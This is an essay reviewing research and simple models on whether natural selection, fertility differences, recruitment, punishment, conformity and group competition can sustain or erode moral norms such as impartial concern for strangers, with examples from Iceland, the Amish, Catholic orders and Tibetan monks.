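Fieder and Huber (2012), in *The Association between Pro-Social Attitude and Reproductive Success*, tried to measure concern for strangers by asking 5,512 men and women who had left Wisconsin high schools in 1957 about voluntary work. On average, men who volunteered had more children than other men, while women who volunteered had fewer than other women. After adjusting for education, income and marital status, male volunteers still had about 9 percent more children, but the coefficients for women imply practically no difference.

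Fieder and Huber asked participants about volunteering when they were in their sixties and had finished having children. A grandmother with a large family may have no time to volunteer, however much she cares about strangers. Voluntary work is also a rough measure of impartial concern because it includes work that helps one's own family, such as coaching a daughter's football team.

No one appears to have published figures on family size for people who score high on impartial beneficence, or for those who divided money equally between friends and strangers in Cappelen and colleagues' survey. Researchers could easily collect these figures by asking people how many children they have. For now, we can't tell whether selection favors impartial concern or acts against it. People who care equally about everyone might have larger families, as other generous people do, or they might tend to be secular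 and highly educated and have smaller ones.

### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how fast selection will change a trait:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the population's average and the average among parents, with each parent weighted by their number of children. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², determines how much of the parents' difference reappears in their children. If parents are less impartial than average only because of their experiences, their children will not inherit the difference.

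As an illustration, suppose that S is −0.05 standard deviations. This would be the case if people one standard deviation above the average for impartial concern had 1.9 children, people at the average had 2, and people one standard deviation below it had 2.1. Suppose also that heritability is 0.5, a little below Bates's twin estimate. Then

R = 0.5 × (−0.05) = −0.025

Average concern would fall by 0.025 standard deviations per generation. If half the population started above some level of concern, 49 percent would be above it after one generation and about 40 percent after ten.

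These numbers are invented, but S is realistic in size. In Akaliyski and colleagues' comparison within countries, support for gender equality that was one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.10 fewer children, out of an average of about 2.2. That is roughly 5 percent, so S would be close to −0.05 for that attitude among women. Selection on impartial concern might be weaker or in the opposite direction.

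Opinions can change much faster than this. Suppose that attitudes to same-sex marriage follow a bell curve, and that everyone beyond a certain point on it is opposed. When 58 percent of Americans were opposed, the average was 0.20 standard deviations on the opposed side of that point. Fourteen years later, when 25 percent were opposed, it was 0.67 standard deviations on the other side. The average had therefore moved by about 0.9 standard deviations. With generations of 30 years, selection in the earlier example would produce a change of about 0.012 standard deviations in the same time, so it would need more than a thousand years to move the average as far.

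The composition effect that Vogl and Freese measured for same-sex marriage is about 0.08 standard deviations on the same scale, three times the response in the example. This is probably because the attitude is closely tied to family life and because children learn from their parents as well as inheriting their genes. The effect is still less than a tenth of the change in opinion.

Same-sex marriage is an extreme case, however. American attitudes to abortion hardly changed between 2004 and 2018, and a shift of 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations per generation may be one of the larger influences on such an attitude. A fair comparison of cultural and genetic change would have to include attitudes that stayed the same as well as those known for changing.

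### Selection in living populations

The breeder's equation can give the wrong answer when something in the environment affects both the trait and family size. If university makes people more impartial and also leads them to have fewer children, S will be negative even if graduates have the same genes, on average, as everyone else. The equation would then predict a genetic decline that doesn't happen. Geneticists avoid this problem by comparing people's DNA with their number of children.

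Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated polygenic scores for education for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. For each standard deviation higher they scored, women had 0.084 fewer children and men had 0.054 fewer.

A parent passes on half of their genes, so mothers' contribution to the change in one generation is half of their effect divided by their average number of children:

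(−0.084 / 2) / 2.84 = −0.015

The same calculation for fathers, who had 2.73 children on average, gives −0.010. The total is −0.025 standard deviations per generation, which happens to match the invented example. Comparing the scores of Icelanders born in different decades gave a similar rate. Kong and colleagues estimated that the score is declining by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, and that the full genetic component of education, most of which the score does not capture, could be declining two to three times as fast.

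Icelandic men with more years of education did not have fewer children, but men with higher genetic scores for education did. A survey of men's education and family size would therefore have missed the genetic selection. A survey of moral attitudes and family size might likewise miss genetic selection, or suggest it where there is none.

Most of the effect came from people who had children very young. When children whose mothers were 21 or younger were left out, women's scores did not correlate with their number of children. If fewer people became parents that young, the selection could therefore disappear within a generation.

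In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022), Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui tested 33 polygenic scores, for traits ranging from body mass to depression, on data from about 410,000 British people. After they adjusted for who volunteers for such research, 23 of the scores were clearly correlated with number of children. Scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health were associated with having fewer children. The effects were small, but similar in the participants' generation and their parents'.

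Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the pattern through the labour market. Someone who can earn more can better afford children, but also gives up more income by taking time off to raise them. Among poorer people and single parents, the lost income seems to matter more, so genetic variants that raise earnings are associated with smaller families. Among richer people, the two effects roughly cancel out. Selection ran in the opposite direction among women who had their first child later. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui conclude that it is probably too early to say whether selection has an important effect on population averages.

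If they are right, selection depends as much on wages and childcare, which change over time, as on the traits themselves. Before the Industrial Revolution, rich men left more descendants than poor men. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes a collection of about 15,000 English wills in which the wealthiest men had nearly twice as many children as the poorest. The relationship between income and family size later reversed in much of the world. Selection on education can also differ between the sexes. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, found that women with only primary education had the most children throughout the study period, while among men born since the 1950s, university graduates came to have the most.

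The Estonian data also show that a trait can change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. Women who had their first child earlier had more children in total, so selection favoured early motherhood. Yet the average age at first birth rose among women born after 1965. Among women with higher education, it rose from 24.4 years for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977.

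*Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* notes that genomic studies provide little information about African and Asian populations and that their results on income and education conflict. Nobody appears to have built a polygenic score for impartial concern and compared it with family size. The research on education shows that selection as strong as in the worked example occurs in living populations, but it does not show that such selection acts on moral attitudes.

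### When slow selection could matter

Kari Stefansson, one of the Icelandic researchers, says the level of education in society will presumably keep rising despite the genetic decline if educational opportunities continue to improve (quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Education genes linked to lower fertility are declining*). Moral teaching could likewise make up for selection against impartial concern, as long as the teaching continues.

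If the teaching stopped, the genetic change would become visible. In the earlier example, school lessons raised the average concern for strangers from 40 points to 60. If selection lowered the average by 0.025 standard deviations per generation, it would fall by about 3 points over ten generations, to 57, and few people would notice. But if schools then dropped the subject, the average would fall to 37 instead of returning to 40. Bringing back the same lessons would raise it only to 57, so restoring the old level of 60 would take slightly better lessons.

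Selection also changes the share of highly committed people more than it changes the average. Suppose a demanding movement finds its natural recruits among the 5 percent of people with the strongest impartial concern. After the same ten generations, only 2.9 percent would reach that level if people still differed from one another as much as before. The movement would have lost about two-fifths of its natural recruits, while the average person would have barely changed.

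Cultural change can reverse, too. If support for a norm rises and falls every century and ends where it began, even a weak pressure in a constant direction could eventually matter more. But differences in family size would have to keep favoring the same values, and the evidence gives little reason to expect this. The link between politics and family size in the United States appeared within a single generation, and the link between income and family size reversed after the Industrial Revolution.

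Waring and colleagues' hypothesis that culture is taking over from genes in human adaptation fits the fact that culture changes faster than genes. It is less convincing as a claim about adaptation, because much of the fast cultural change of the last century has led people to have fewer children, which is not adaptive in the biological sense. Culture also creates genetic selection. The contraceptive pill, long university courses and careers for women all changed who has children and when, and so changed which genetic variants become more common.

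## Can an ethics last if its followers have few children?

The simplest model of how family size affects a norm leaves out the fact that some followers' children abandon the norm and some outsiders' children adopt it. When the model includes both, a norm whose followers have few children can settle at a stable share of the population instead of disappearing.

### Retention and recruitment

Let x be the share of adults who hold the norm, and F their fertility relative to everyone else's. Retention, r, is the share of children raised in the norm who keep to it as adults. Recruitment, c, is the share of children raised outside it who adopt it. For every 1 − x children that outsiders have, followers have Fx. A share r of the followers' children stay and a share c of the outsiders' children join, so the norm's share in the next generation is

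x′ = (rFx + c(1 − x)) / (Fx + 1 − x)

With complete retention and no recruitment, this is the earlier model again.

A celibate order has F = 0, and the formula reduces to x′ = c. The order's share of each generation is the share of other people's children it recruits, however large the order was before. If it recruits 1 percent of them each generation, it stays at 1 percent. If recruitment then drops to 0.2 percent, the order loses four-fifths of its share within a generation.

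Now take a group whose members do have children, but 30 percent fewer than other people (F = 0.7). It keeps 80 percent of them and recruits 5 percent of everyone else's. If half the population belongs at first, the share falls to 36 percent after one generation, 26 percent after two, and 14 percent after five. If only 1 percent belongs at first, the share rises to 5.5 percent and then 8 percent. Both paths lead to the same place, which we can find by setting x′ equal to x:

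(1 − F)x² − (1 − rF + c)x + c = 0

With these numbers the equation is 0.3x² − 0.49x + 0.05 = 0. Its solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.11, so the group settles at about 11 percent of the population. About 42 percent of its members in each generation are recruits. The table shows how the steady share changes with the assumptions.

| Relative fertility (F) | Retention (r) | Recruitment (c) | Steady share |
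|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 1% | 2.3% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 10% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 20% |

The group dies out without recruitment, but it survives if it recruits even 1 percent of outsiders' children in each generation. Its share of the population would nearly double if its members had as many children as everyone else, or if it doubled its recruitment rate. To hold half the population with the same fertility and retention, it would have to recruit 29 percent of outsiders' children in every generation.

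The formula treats recruitment as fixed, but people are less likely to join a movement if they never meet anyone who belongs to it. Suppose instead that each follower recruits k outsiders in a lifetime, in a population of steady size. A small group then grows only if rF + k is greater than 1. In the example rF is 0.56, so each follower raises 0.56 followers on average and must recruit another 0.44 to keep the group from shrinking, while a celibate follower must recruit one. A group that falls short of this will dwindle to nothing, whereas with fixed recruitment it would recover. Movements that reach people through books or broadcasts are probably closer to the fixed case than those that rely on personal contact.

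### If willingness to join is heritable

Assuming fixed recruitment also means assuming that each generation is as easy to persuade as the last. If willingness to join is partly heritable and those who join have no children, the pool of likely recruits will shrink.

We can use the breeder's equation to estimate how fast willingness to join a celibate order would decline. Suppose that willingness follows a bell curve with a heritability of 0.5, that the most willing 1 percent of people join, and that everyone else has the same number of children on average. The average parent is then 0.027 standard deviations less willing than the average person, so willingness falls by about 0.013 standard deviations in the first generation. After ten generations, 0.73 percent of people would be willing enough to join. After twenty generations, or about five hundred years, 0.56 percent would be, so the order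 would still have more than half its recruits.

A larger order would use up its pool of willing recruits much faster. If the most willing 10 percent joined at first, only 3 percent would be willing enough to join after ten generations.

These figures assume that joining stays equally attractive. To offset ten generations of selection, the smaller order would need to become only about 0.12 standard deviations more attractive, perhaps by shortening its training or improving its reputation. For comparison, Americans' views on same-sex marriage moved by about 0.9 standard deviations in fourteen years. The larger order would need to become about 0.6 standard deviations more attractive, which would be hard to do while keeping its rule unchanged.

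The economist Robert Rowthorn modelled the opposite case in 2011, religions whose members have large families. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* (Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman, 2012) restates his model. In the model, people carry one of two variants of a gene, and one variant makes them more likely to become religious and less likely to leave. Believers marry only other believers and have more children than unbelievers. Carriers of the religious variant are more often believers, so they have more children on average. Some of those children leave the faith and carry the variant into the secular population. Eventually everyone has the variant, even if many believers leave, but belief never becomes universal because people keep switching in both directions.

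By the same reasoning, if the followers of an ethics have small families, receptiveness to it falls, even in families that have never heard of the movement.

But Rowthorn's result depends on believers never marrying unbelievers. Creanza and colleagues cite surveys in which 62 to 91 percent of people in various religious groups had married within their group. They allowed for some mixed marriages in a related model, where the gene affects how many children believers have, and found that both variants could persist. In one example, believers with the religious variant had a fertility advantage of 12 percent over unbelievers, and believers without it had an advantage of 11 percent. In the end, 65 percent of people were believers and 82 percent carried the religious variant. When both advantages were 12 percent, the religious variant disappeared.

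An outcome that reverses with a change of one percentage point is of little use for prediction. The gene is also hypothetical. If many variants each had a small effect, their frequencies would shift more gradually.

### Teachers as cultural parents

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that having few children can itself help people pass on their values, so recruitment may be a more dependable way to make up for small families than it looks.

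*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews Boyd and Richerson's work and the models that followed it. Boyd and Richerson distinguish biological parents from "cultural parents", the people from whom others learn. Most people can become parents, but only one person can run a given company, and competing for such positions takes time that could have gone into raising a family. Many people see those who succeed and may copy their way of life, even if no one tries to teach it. Boyd and Richerson showed that even small differences in people's tendency to become cultural parents can favour behaviour that leads them to have fewer children.

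A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that people who hold a certain value have 20 percent fewer children than others but are twice as likely to become teachers. Each child learns the value, or its absence, from a teacher with probability a and from a parent otherwise. While the value is rare, its share is multiplied in each generation by

0.8(1 − a) + 2a

This is greater than 1 if a is more than one-sixth. So if more than one-sixth of children take their values from a teacher, the value spreads even though its followers have fewer children. If more than a third do, it eventually replaces the alternative altogether. Between those levels, both persist.

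Wilson claimed that genes hold culture on a leash. In *Not by Genes Alone* (2005), Boyd and Richerson accept the leash but compare culture to a large, clever dog, so it is hard to tell in any given case whether genes or culture is leading. Irons explains in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution* that, on their theory, people evolved to imitate because imitation adapts them to a changing environment faster than genetic evolution or learning alone would. Imitation can be useful on average and still lead people to copy a norm that leaves them with fewer children, and selection can't easily remove the bad results without losing the good ones.

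A weaker version of Wilson's point still holds. If copying teachers and celebrities left people with fewer descendants for long enough, selection would favour those who paid more attention to their parents. But that could take thousands of years, and the norms that had this effect would keep changing in the meantime.

In a later model by Ihara and Feldman, parents pass on a preference for education, which gives teachers more influence, and a small-family norm then spreads through teachers faster than it could through parents. Kendal and colleagues found in their model that such a norm can spread even against strong natural selection if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to a large-family norm. In a model by Fogarty and colleagues, the spread of norms does not lower fertility where learning from peers is restricted. This fits the experience of closed groups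 such as the Amish, who have continued to have large families in a low-fertility country.

Colleran points out that many of these models assume that high-status people have fewer children, but don't explain why. Approaches based on the costs and benefits of raising children often make the same predictions about individuals, so a fall in family size among educated people doesn't show that they copied anyone. The models do show that an ethics can have many followers even if they have few children, which is enough to answer an argument that it can't.

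### Will low fertility last?

Demographers have a similar disagreement about whole populations. If people from large families tend to have large families themselves, low birth rates and any way of life that depends on them might be temporary.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, conclude that low fertility can last only if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing. In Colleran's description of their models, 80 percent of people start with a latent preference for small families and can pick up a low-fertility lifestyle from others. With a single such lifestyle and faithful transmission from parents to children, fertility falls as the lifestyle spreads. Then the people who were never attracted to it have more children, who inherit their resistance, and high fertility returns. With many lifestyles, someone who resists one may be attracted to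 the next, so fertility can stay low.

A steady supply of new causes, careers and communities could keep birth rates low indefinitely, even if each lasted only a few generations. A demanding ethical movement might therefore be replaced by a newer movement rather than by people with large families.

Kolk and colleagues note that the link between the family sizes of parents and children has been substantial and growing. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, after adjusting for socioeconomic factors, the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. France may be unusual, since most earlier studies of developed countries found a stable or growing link. Even so, a model that assumes a constant or growing link could be wrong about the next century.

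Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, question whether high-fertility groups must eventually make the population grow. They count only women, so that an average of one daughter each keeps numbers steady. A high-fertility group that receives no recruits will shrink if

retention × daughters per woman < 1

A group can shrink even if outsiders' children can join it. In Arenberg and colleagues' example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average and other women have 0.33. The group keeps 80 percent of its own daughters, and 25 percent of other women's daughters join it. Without those recruits, each woman in the group would leave an average of 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 successors. With them, the group's share of women settles at about three-quarters, but both the group and the whole population still shrink by about 1.3 percent per generation.

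Low fertility lasts in the example even though there are only two ways of life and no new ones appear, which also answers Kolk and colleagues. Their first model assumed that ways of life are passed on very faithfully, and ordinary defection is enough to change its result.

Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that fertility will stay high in high-fertility groups. They studied women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries. The number of children women had by age 30 fell from earlier to later birth cohorts in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city. Arenberg and colleagues criticise a model by Collins and Page, in which fertility depends only on that of the previous generation, because it implies that birth rates in developed countries should have been rising for the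 last fifty years.

The economists Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa are more confident that such groups will last. The abstract of *Composition Beats Collapse*, reprinted in New Economics Papers (2025), describes simulations based on American and global data on religion. Parents in the model choose how much effort to put into passing on their tradition. In models of this type, parents in a minority usually try harder because their children are less likely to pick up the tradition from anyone else. In the simulations, groups with persistently high fertility survive, grow as a share of the population, and eventually raise the overall birth rate. Muslims become the largest group after ten generations in the main global simulation.

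Both results follow from their assumptions, which differ mainly on whether some groups will keep having large families and keep enough of their children in the group. Galiani and Sosa's forecast covers ten generations, or at least 250 years, while the family sizes that Arenberg and colleagues tracked fell sharply in forty years. I put more weight on the observed decline, but a single group that kept having large families could eventually matter a great deal.

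### Shakers, Catholic sisters and the Amish

Some communities come close to the extreme cases in the retention and recruitment model. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that came to America from England in 1774, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and two by 2017. They raised orphans, but most of these children left when they grew up. The model predicts this kind of decline for a group with no births, few converts and low retention.

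Catholic religious orders have lasted much longer on the same terms, but their numbers can fall quickly. The Center for Applied Research in the Apostolate, at Georgetown University, counted about 180,000 Catholic sisters in the United States in 1965 and just over 40,000 in 2020. Fewer women entered, and many who had entered left. Lower fertility can't explain the drop, because sisters had no children in either period, and a genetic decline in willingness to join couldn't have happened so fast.

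*Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) reports that up to 40 percent of men in early twentieth-century Mongolia became Buddhist monks. A society can sustain celibacy more easily among men than among women, because the number of births depends mainly on women. Polygyny was widespread in Mongolia, so many of the women whom monks might have married could share a husband and still have children. In Thailand, monasticism declined in the 1960s after the government made schooling compulsory and new jobs made sons less dependent on their parents.

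The Amish, by contrast, have large families and recruit almost no one. Their ethics requires them to give up cars and much other technology, which goes against many inclinations, but it doesn't reduce how many children they have. Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran write in *Assortative Mating, Class, and Caste* that the Amish descend almost entirely from about 200 founders in the eighteenth century. Their population grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, doubling every 16 years on average. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College counted about 400,000 in 2024, which implies a doubling time of about 21 years since 2013.

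Harpending and Cochran report that the Amish have more than six children per family, and that 10 to 15 percent of young people leave, compared with 18 to 24 percent in the past. Six children means about three daughters, so with 85 percent retention each woman has 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 daughters who stay. The Amish could lose nearly two-thirds of their children and still maintain their numbers. A group with 2.2 children per couple and no recruits would have to keep about 91 percent of its children to do the same.

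Harpending and Cochran suggest that genetic change partly explains why fewer Amish leave than before. If those who leave are by temperament less suited to Amish life, each generation that stays will be better suited to it than the last. This is plausible, but better jobs within the community or a less attractive world outside it could also explain the fall. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether those who leave differ genetically from their siblings who stay.

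Religious Americans in general have larger families than other Americans, but they retain a much smaller share of their children than the Amish do. Arenberg and colleagues report that the religious share of Americans fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. If religious couples had 20 percent more children than others, about 61 percent of the next generation would have grown up in religious homes, and a net three in ten of them would have had to leave religion for the share to fall to 43 percent. Over about a generation, people changing their minds outweighed the difference in family size.

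### Tibetan monks and their brothers

In the model, monks have no children, but their fertility may be the wrong figure to use. If parents decide which of their children become monks, whether the norm lasts might depend more on how many grandchildren those parents have.

*Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) examined celibacy among Amdo Tibetan farmers and herders in western China, where until recently parents often sent a son to the monastery. The study covered 530 households in 21 villages, including 268 living monks. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and about as many as only sons. The wives of men with a monk brother had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one.

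The proposed explanation is that brothers compete for their parents' land and animals. A monk doesn't need an inheritance, so his brothers have more wealth with which to marry. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can then favour celibacy, because his relatives' extra children can make up for the ones he doesn't have. Micheletti and colleagues' mathematical model suggests that parents can benefit from making a minority of their sons celibate, but selection would not favour celibacy if the sons decided for themselves. In these villages, parents sent boys to the monastery between the ages of 7 and 10.

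von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, argue that the gain for brothers is too small. In a family with two sons, one son with 1.75 times the usual number of children doesn't make up for a brother who has none, because two ordinary sons would have twice the usual number between them. The gain would be large enough with three sons, but the government limited these families to three children, and families with two sons and a daughter should outnumber those with three sons by about three to one. They also object that the comparison of grandfathers included men with one son or none, who were unlikely to have a monk son in any case.

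*Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2023) presents new analyses in reply. Among first-born men with one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the others. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues add that the gain doesn't have to be twofold, because younger brothers who were not monks had only 0.45 children on average, compared with 1.08 for first-borns. On these figures, two lay brothers would have 1.53 children between them, while a first-born with a monk brother would have about 1.72.

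Part of the gap between 0.45 and 1.08 is probably due to age. The sample included men born as late as 2000, who were about 17 at the time of the survey, and younger brothers had less time to have children before it.

The new analysis of grandfathers is more informative. Among 236 men with at least two sons, those with a monk son had an estimated 14 percent more grandchildren, but the confidence interval ran from 14 percent fewer to 51 percent more. Micheletti and colleagues conclude that having a monk son doesn't appear to reduce a man's number of grandchildren, but the result is also compatible with a moderate reduction. Other researchers can't easily check the results, because publishing the full data would make 43 percent of the grandfathers identifiable.

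Other evidence fits the idea that monks help their families. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* found that older people in the same population were less likely to die over seven years if their household included a monk. Šaffa and colleagues compared 352 societies and found that lifelong religious celibacy was more common where people married one spouse at a time and inherited land. Monks were more common where the groom's family paid for a marriage, and nuns where the bride's family did. Economic pressure on families therefore seems to influence where celibacy takes hold, although several of these effects were uncertain and the comparison did not measure competition between siblings or numbers of grandchildren.

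So celibacy may have reduced these families' number of descendants only slightly, or not at all, but the explanation doesn't extend to every demanding norm. It applies only when parents make the decision and property stays in the family. It doesn't fit an adult who joins an order against her parents' wishes, or someone who gives an inheritance to strangers, since that leaves less for nieces and nephews.

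### Depending on other people's children

An ethics that survives by recruitment depends on outsiders to keep raising children who can be persuaded to adopt it. This dependence is easy to overlook when the movement is small, because a celibate order that takes in one person in a hundred hardly affects the supply of recruits. Such an order can last as long as the supply does, but it can't control how many children outsiders have or how they raise them.

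A rough projection shows how the order could dwindle even if it keeps recruiting the same share of the open society's children. Suppose the open society, whose children are free to join the order, shrinks by a fifth in each generation. An insular group starts at 1 percent of the population, doubles in each generation and keeps all its children. The order recruits 1 percent of the open society's children and none of the insular group's. After five generations, the open society has a third of its original numbers, the insular group is about as large, and the order gets a third as many recruits as it did at first. After eight generations, the open society makes up 6 percent of the population, and the order's share of the whole population has fallen from 1 percent to about 0.06 percent.

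If insular groups replace everyone else, as Hanson forecasts, an ethics that spreads by recruiting would have fewer people to talk to, even if its recruiters remained as persuasive as ever with those they reached.

The projection changes considerably if some people leave the insular group. Suppose the group still doubles each generation, even after losing 10 percent of its children to the open society. The open society then stops shrinking after about six generations and begins to grow. In the long run it settles at about 16 percent of the population, and the order at about 0.16 percent. The Amish keep close to 90 percent of their children, so even very successful insular groups may give a recruiting movement many people to persuade.

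Relying on recruits also limits how widely such a norm can spread. If everyone followed it and the average couple had 1.5 children, there would be no outsiders left to recruit. Everyone might still follow the norm, but the population would shrink by about a quarter each generation. If everyone followed a rule of celibacy, nobody would be left after one lifetime. Monastic traditions generally avoid this by asking only some believers to be celibate, while the others marry and raise children in the faith.

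An ethics of equal concern for strangers depends less on recruiting outsiders, because it doesn't forbid anyone to have children. If its followers had as many children as other people, kept 80 percent of them as followers and recruited 1 percent of everyone else's, they would settle at about 5 percent of the population. If they kept 95 percent instead, they would settle at about 17 percent.

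## How do institutions sustain norms that go against inclination?

An ethical system that depends on recruits also has to keep them from going back to what they would rather do. Institutions can help. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) describes them as mechanisms that structure social interactions and change what people gain or lose by cooperating. They range from gossip and taboos to courts and police forces.

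### Punishment can stabilise almost any rule

Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that a group can sustain practically any rule if its members punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish rule-breakers.

Suppose that m neighbours punish each violation, and that each of them costs the violator p. If following the rule costs k, obeying is cheaper than disobeying when

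mp > k

Punishing also takes effort. Let e be the cost of punishing one violator, and v the number of violators in a year. If neighbours treat a failure to punish like any other violation, punishing is cheaper than looking away when

mp > ev

Suppose a village of 50 people requires a long fast that leaves each of them 10 units worse off a year. If someone skips it, each of the other 49 villagers punishes them, perhaps by refusing to lend tools, and each punishment takes away 1 unit. Someone who skips the fast therefore saves 10 units and loses 49. Suppose also that one villager lapses each year anyway, and that punishing the lapse leaves each neighbour 0.5 units worse off. A neighbour who doesn't punish the lapse saves 0.5 units but is punished in turn and loses almost 50. So the villagers keep fasting and punishing, even if none of them likes the fast.

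The calculation doesn't depend on the rule's purpose. The village could enforce a duty to give to strangers, or a ban on doing so, in the same way.

Whether the rule lasts depends on how many people already enforce it. If only five villagers punish, people skip the fast because they lose 5 units by skipping it and avoid losing 10 by fasting. In a village where everyone else breaks the rule, a lone enforcer would lose 24.5 units a year by punishing 49 neighbours, and nobody would object if the enforcer stopped. The model therefore explains how a demanding rule can last, but not how it starts.

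Reciprocity, in which people help those who help them, sustains such norms less well than punishment does. In *Punishment and the strategic structure of moral systems*, Sripada considers ten people who each agree to cooperate as long as all the others do. If one cheats, the other nine can respond only by withdrawing their own cooperation, which hurts them as well as the cheat. Punishment can target only the cheat. It can also support taboos and rituals, which often involve no exchange of favours that anyone could withdraw.

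But people can free-ride on punishment too. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing defectors provides a public good, which benefits even those who cooperate but never punish. Punishing these non-punishers raises the same problem again, because some people will leave that to others as well. In Henrich and Boyd's model, the advantage of shirking shrinks at each further step because occasions for punishment become rarer, and a weak tendency to copy the majority is then enough to prevent shirking.

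Real people may not punish those who fail to punish others. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls it questionable to assume that humans do. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani had 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States play six economic games, and found that the most common strategy was never to punish.

Unlike most players in such games, villagers gossip about an offender, agree that punishment would be legitimate, and then act together. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd et al., 2010) models punishers who first signal that they are willing, and go ahead only if enough others have signalled too. Coordination makes a large difference because punishers who act alone often lose more than the resulting cooperation is worth.

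People also learn to accept a system of punishment when it benefits them. Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, describes an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which players chose in each of 30 rounds between a group that allowed punishment and one that didn't. Most began in the group without punishment. Free-riding soon ruined that group, and the great majority moved to the other one, where contributions rose almost to the maximum. In experiments by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, two groups that could talk before playing quickly agreed on a plan and on penalties. They obtained about 95 percent of the possible yield after fees and fines.

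These players were enforcing a rule that made them richer. People who give to strangers abroad get no such return, so the experiments are weaker evidence that people would set up penalties for not giving.

### Conformity and prestige

Conformity can hold a norm in place without any penalties. Suppose that every young person looks at three adults and does what most of them do. If x is the share of adults who follow the norm, the chance that all three do is x³, and the chance that exactly two do is 3x²(1 − x). The share of young people who take it up is therefore

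3x² − 2x³

About 90 percent of the young adopt the norm when 80 percent of adults follow it, but only 35 percent do when 40 percent of adults follow it.

Inclination leads some people to abandon the norm. If one in ten of the young people who take it up later drop it, the norm settles at 83 percent of the population if it starts above 67 percent, and disappears if it starts below that. If more than one in nine drop it, the norm disappears wherever it starts. So a norm that relies on conformity may look secure for generations and then collapse after a small increase in the share of people who find it too hard.

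Prestige also helps sustain norms that go against inclination if people copy those they admire. An admired teacher makes a hard rule more attractive by keeping it, but can undo that effect by quietly dropping the rule.

The evidence that people conform in this way when deciding whether to cooperate is fairly weak. Smith reports that experiments seldom find the kind of conformity that would make a group's members more alike. In economic games, players tend to copy whoever earns the most, who is often the most selfish player. Few researchers have studied whether adults learn cooperation from prestigious people.

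Conformity may also preserve stated norms better than behaviour. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, a norm they probably adopted from higher-status neighbours, but parents invest more in daughters. Smith reports the same mismatch among Tibetan herders. An ethical system can therefore persist as a stated ideal long after most people have stopped living by it.

*Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues, 2025) models stated beliefs and behaviour separately. People in the model benefit from material payoffs, from agreeing with others, and from acting as they say people should. When cooperation requires a larger material sacrifice, behaviour can come to match shared beliefs more closely, but the population can also split into two groups that differ in how much they cooperate and how much they care about conforming. Hardship might therefore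 leave a demanding norm with a strict minority and few other followers.

### Competition between groups

Punishment and conformity can stabilise bad rules as easily as good ones. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think competition between groups does much to determine which rules survive. In this process, called cultural group selection, norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or are copied by them.

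Cultural group selection can work even when the losers of a conflict survive. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) describe wars between clans in highland New Guinea, after which most of the defeated fled and joined other clans. Refugees bring their genes, so genetic differences between clans soon fade. But if they adopt their hosts' customs, the defeated clan's customs disappear and the remaining clans stay culturally distinct.

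Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used such cases to estimate how fast cultural group selection works. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives their estimated extinction rate as 10 percent of clans every 25 years. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, gives a figure of 18 percent for one people, the Mae Enga.

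We can use these rates to estimate how fast a useful norm could spread at best. Suppose that clans without the norm die out at the observed rate, clans with it never do, and the surviving clans split to fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. At 10 percent per generation, the norm would take about 42 generations, or just over a thousand years, to spread from one clan in ten to nine in ten. At 18 percent, it would take about 550 years. Soltis and colleagues similarly concluded that a single norm would need 500 to 1,000 years.

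By the same arithmetic, if followers had 10 percent fewer children than others, group selection could roughly offset this through a 10 percent difference in extinction. If they had 30 percent fewer, their clans would still decline relative to other clans.

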